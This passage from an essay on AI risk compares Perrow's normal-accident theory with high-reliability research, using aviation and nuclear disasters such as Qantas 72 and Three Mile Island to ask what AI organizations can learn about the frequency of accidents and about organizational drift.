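Charles Perrow developed his explanation of Three Mile Island into a general theory, which he published in 1984 as *Normal Accidents*. He argued that accidents are inevitable in systems whose parts interact in ways operators cannot understand at the time and are also *tightly coupled*, so trouble in one part quickly spreads to others. As Williams and Yampolskiy summarize the theory, organizations can't escape these accidents by rearranging authority, because giving local operators more freedom loosens the coupling but makes the system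 more complex, while central control makes the system less complex but tightens the coupling.

Researchers who study high-reliability organizations disagree, pointing to organizations that run dangerous technology for long periods without a major accident. These organizations put safety first, train continually, often in simulators, and let people close to a problem make decisions within a strong common culture. Kroll and colleagues also draw on this research, and note that a system with unreliable parts can sometimes perform safely if people actively manage the weaknesses.

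Aviation's record seems to favour Perrow's critics. The flaw behind the Qantas dives caused one known accident in 28 million flight hours. An aircraft that flies 4,000 hours a year would take 7,000 years to fly that long, so it would almost certainly never have an "inevitable" accident that occurs at that rate. Williams and Yampolskiy cite Shrivastava and colleagues for the general point that inevitability does not matter in practice if the expected wait for an accident is longer than the system's life.

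But a fleet of 1,000 such aircraft would reach 28 million hours in seven years. The critics' point applies well to a single machine but much less well to a design with many copies. A widely used AI model is more like the fleet, and may do as much work in a day as one company's system does in years.

Of these accidents, Qantas 72 fits the theory best, because the dives required an unlikely interaction between a mislabelled value and a timing rule that worked as its designers intended. Three Mile Island, though more famous, is a weaker example. The Davis-Besse crew had understood nearly the same fault in about 20 minutes, and engineers had written about the problem before the accident, so better communication could have prevented it.

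Neither theory is easy to refute, because Perrow's supporters can treat any long safe period as luck that will run out, and their opponents can reply to any accident that the organization had stopped being highly reliable. It is more useful to ask how often accidents happen and whether the rate falls as people learn. Researchers can answer this for aviation because the industry counts flight hours and investigates failures. There is no equally good count of AI tasks and errors, so nobody can yet say which theory would better fit an AI industry.

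### What other writers on AI take from these disasters

Most papers that apply such disasters to AI focus more on the organizations behind the instruments than on the instruments themselves. Barkett and colleagues use Three Mile Island, the 737 MAX and the 1986 *Challenger* space shuttle disaster to explain the *normalization of deviance*, in which a practice that breaks safety norms comes to seem normal because nothing bad has happened yet. They name four causes: pressure to produce, false assurance from past success, divisions within an organization that keep information from the people who need it, and regulators who become too close to the companies they oversee.

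Two of these causes appear in the history of misleading instruments. Airbus and its regulator were reassured by earlier flights that had lost their airspeed readings and landed safely. At Babcock & Wilcox, Kelly's memo about the injection pumps did not change the training in time. In both cases, organizations had evidence of a problem before the accident and failed to act on it. This complicates the argument about undirected errors, because a true sign of failure is necessary for correction but often not enough.

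Kroll and colleagues reach a similar view from a wider set of disasters, including Air France 447. They argue that organizations push difficult decisions onto operators and then blame the operators when things go wrong. A company that makes an employee responsible for approving an AI agent's work may do the same if the employee sees only the agent's own report. They also warn that a system can be unsafe even when all its components work correctly.

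Historical comparisons can be useful even when the technologies differ greatly. In *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, Hatz (2025) reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history, many of them about weapons and treaties. She found that the comparison often did not depend on close similarity. For example, it was used to learn why a policy that worked for nuclear technology would fail for AI. The difference between a valve and a model in training is useful in the same way, because it shows where a remedy borrowed from reactors could fail.

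Barkett and colleagues acknowledge several limits to their comparison. They chose famous disasters, so their cases illustrate how organizations drift towards failure but not how often they do. An engineer can inspect a rubber seal for damage, but it is often unclear whether an AI model's odd behaviour is a warning at all. AI companies also discuss their risks far more openly than NASA, the NRC or Boeing did at a similar stage. Changes to these companies' safety policies could reflect either drift or learning. Barkett and colleagues propose checking whether the changes follow new safety evidence, which would suggest learning, or competitors' moves, which would suggest drift.
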